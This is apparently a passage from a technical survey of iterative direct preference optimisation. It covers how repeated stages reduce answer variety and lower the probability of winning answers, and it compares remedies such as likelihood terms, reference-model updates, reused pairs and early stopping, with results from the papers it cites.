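Repeated optimisation concentrates probability on the highest-scoring answers. In the three-response example with a moving reference and β = 1, the chance that two samples match is 56% for the SFT policy, 36% after one stage, 41% after two, 65% after three and 84% after four. Variety rises at first because the best answer starts out rare. Roe and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their DPO runs, where the policy's output became less predictable as the trait grew, then more predictable in the runs that lost coherence.

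The loss of variety leaves later stages with fewer preference pairs, because two identical answers cannot form a pair. On mathematics problems, a pair needs one right and one wrong solution, so a prompt yields no pairs once its samples are all right or all wrong.

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy through six stages of DPO on mathematics problems, using the previous stage's policy as the reference. The variety of its solutions fell steadily, and fell faster with 50 samples per problem at each stage than with 10. Accuracy on GSM8K still rose by 10 to 12 points and usually peaked between the fourth and sixth stages. The chance that at least one of 50 solutions was right hardly changed, so training mostly made the policy more likely to give correct solutions it could already find.

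Their remedy pools the samples from all stages and picks a varied subset for training. It first discards solutions that are very unlike the rest, since these are often poor. It then adds one solution at a time, always the one that makes the chosen set most varied. With 50 samples per problem, this raised a measure of distinct phrases in correct GSM8K solutions from 0.31 to 0.45, while accuracy was about the same (72.2% compared with 71.8%). Pooling alone raised the measure only to 0.35, and with 10 samples on the harder MATH dataset it slightly reduced variety, so the selection mattered more than the old data. The study covers one model and one type of task.

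### Good answers that become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios of the two answers. Suppose both have a probability of 1%. Making the winner ten times as likely lowers the loss as much as making the loser a tenth as likely. But the first change takes 9 percentage points of probability from other answers, while the second frees only 0.9 points. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can keep falling as the loser's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the winner. The two answers often share much of their wording, so training against the loser can also make the winner less likely.

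Tang and colleagues found that the winning answers in their training data became less likely, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test data. Further passes over the same pairs do not seem to correct this. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.6% of the winning answers that became less likely in the first pass continued to do so in each of the next three. Those passes reused the same pairs, unlike stages that collect fresh answers. Fresh answers help to correct the problem, so the risk is greatest when stages reuse old pairs.

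A direct remedy is to train the policy to imitate the winner as well. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added this term to the DPO loss:

−α · log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|

"Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization" adds a term to the DPO loss, weighted by α, that raises the log-probability of winning solutions. The term has a similar role to the positive constant that DeepMind added to its online training signals. In each of four stages, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems, and correct solutions were paired with incorrect ones. After one stage with α = 1, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 61.8%, and the log-probability of its winning solutions fell during training.

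Later stages brought the score to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. A single stage with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, so more data alone does not explain the second stage's gain. Pang and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains partly to reusing the same problems.

The added term has limits. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes a case in which the losing answers became more likely too. If a label is wrong, the term also trains the policy to imitate a bad answer. Pang and colleagues largely avoided this by checking the final answers. The term does not prevent the loss of variety either, since Qin and colleagues used it in all their runs and still saw that loss.

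### Instability in a robot policy

Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, found the same problem outside language models, in diffusion policies that control simulated robot arms. These policies generate movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. DPO for these policies replaces log-probability with denoising error, where a lower error corresponds to a more likely movement. When they repeated DPO with fresh samples and a moving reference, training was unstable. The policy could lower the loss by getting worse at reconstructing the losing movements, without getting better at reconstructing the winning ones.

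They made several changes at once:

- They capped the losing movement's contribution. With Δ_w as the reduction in error on the winner and Δ_l as the increase on the loser, the loss used Δ_w + min(Δ_l, 0.02) and added a penalty when Δ_l went above 0.02.
- They kept recent movements in two stores, one of 40 preferred episodes and one of 50 low-ranked ones, and paired them at random. Each update therefore drew on more than the latest batch.
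- They limited the size of each gradient and used a moving average of the policy's weights.

Rho and colleagues report that training became much more stable, but they give no figures for the instability and did not test the changes separately. This DPO policy was a baseline for their own method, which steered the robots further towards new movements.

### What each remedy holds in place

| Remedy | What it holds in place | Price |
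|---|---|---|
| Restarting from the SFT policy | Starting weights | Every stage has to repeat earlier training |
| Merged reference | An average of past policies | Slower movement, and several policies to store |
| Gradual or periodic reference updates | The recent policy only | Greater distance from the SFT policy |
| Likelihood term | Probability of winning answers | The policy also imitates wrongly labelled winners |
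| Length penalty | Answer length | Less reward for answers that need to be long |
| Old pairs | Earlier preferences | Slower adaptation, and old errors remain |
| Early stopping | The best policy so far | Repeated evaluation, and no later gains |

Updating the reference carries errors forward, but it has also been proposed as a remedy. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) introduce a version called TR-DPO. It trains on a fixed dataset and either moves the reference's parameters part of the way towards the policy's after every step or copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Like Li and colleagues, they argue that a new reference restarts stalled training, which may help to reverse an early fall in the probability of the preferred responses.

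The gradual version does little to keep the policy near its starting point. In the main experiments, each step moved the reference 60% of the way to the policy, so after five steps only 1% of the weight remained on the original. The policies ended further from the SFT policy, but in a comparison across β values, GPT-4 gave higher scores to policies trained with a moving reference than to others at the same large KL. A weaker overall penalty therefore does not fully explain the benefit. That comparison used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 150 prompts.

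On AlpacaEval 2, periodically updating the reference raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy from 18.2% to 27.7%, but the gain was only 2.5 points when training started from Meta's chat model. On Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, gradual updates won 40.0% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 47.8%, with the rest tied. With a 12-billion-parameter model, both gradual and periodic updates lost slightly to ordinary DPO. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), updating only the reference worked less well than updating the answers too.

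Reusing preference pairs from earlier stages can keep a policy from returning to bad answers it had stopped giving. Once the policy stops giving a bad answer, new pairs no longer contain it, so nothing in the latest data discourages it. At each stage, Tsai and colleagues reused up to 30% of the previous stage's pairs and 15% of those from the stage before that. The Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o was 44.9% with the old pairs and 35.0% without them. The raw win rate differed by only 3.5 points, and the policy trained with old pairs wrote much longer answers, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the length adjustment. These results come from a single run of each version.

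Early stopping needs a measure that training has not already exploited. Pang and colleagues chose how long to train each stage by testing on 1,000 held-out problems with known answers. For open-ended tasks, the natural equivalent is held-out human judgements, but none of the experiments in this section used them to decide when to stop. Detecting small declines would take many comparisons. A developer would need about 6,000 for each policy to distinguish win rates of 61.5% and 59.7% against the SFT policy at two standard errors. Comparing the two policies directly would take about 2,800 in total, and detecting a fall as large as the one on UltraFeedback would take far fewer.
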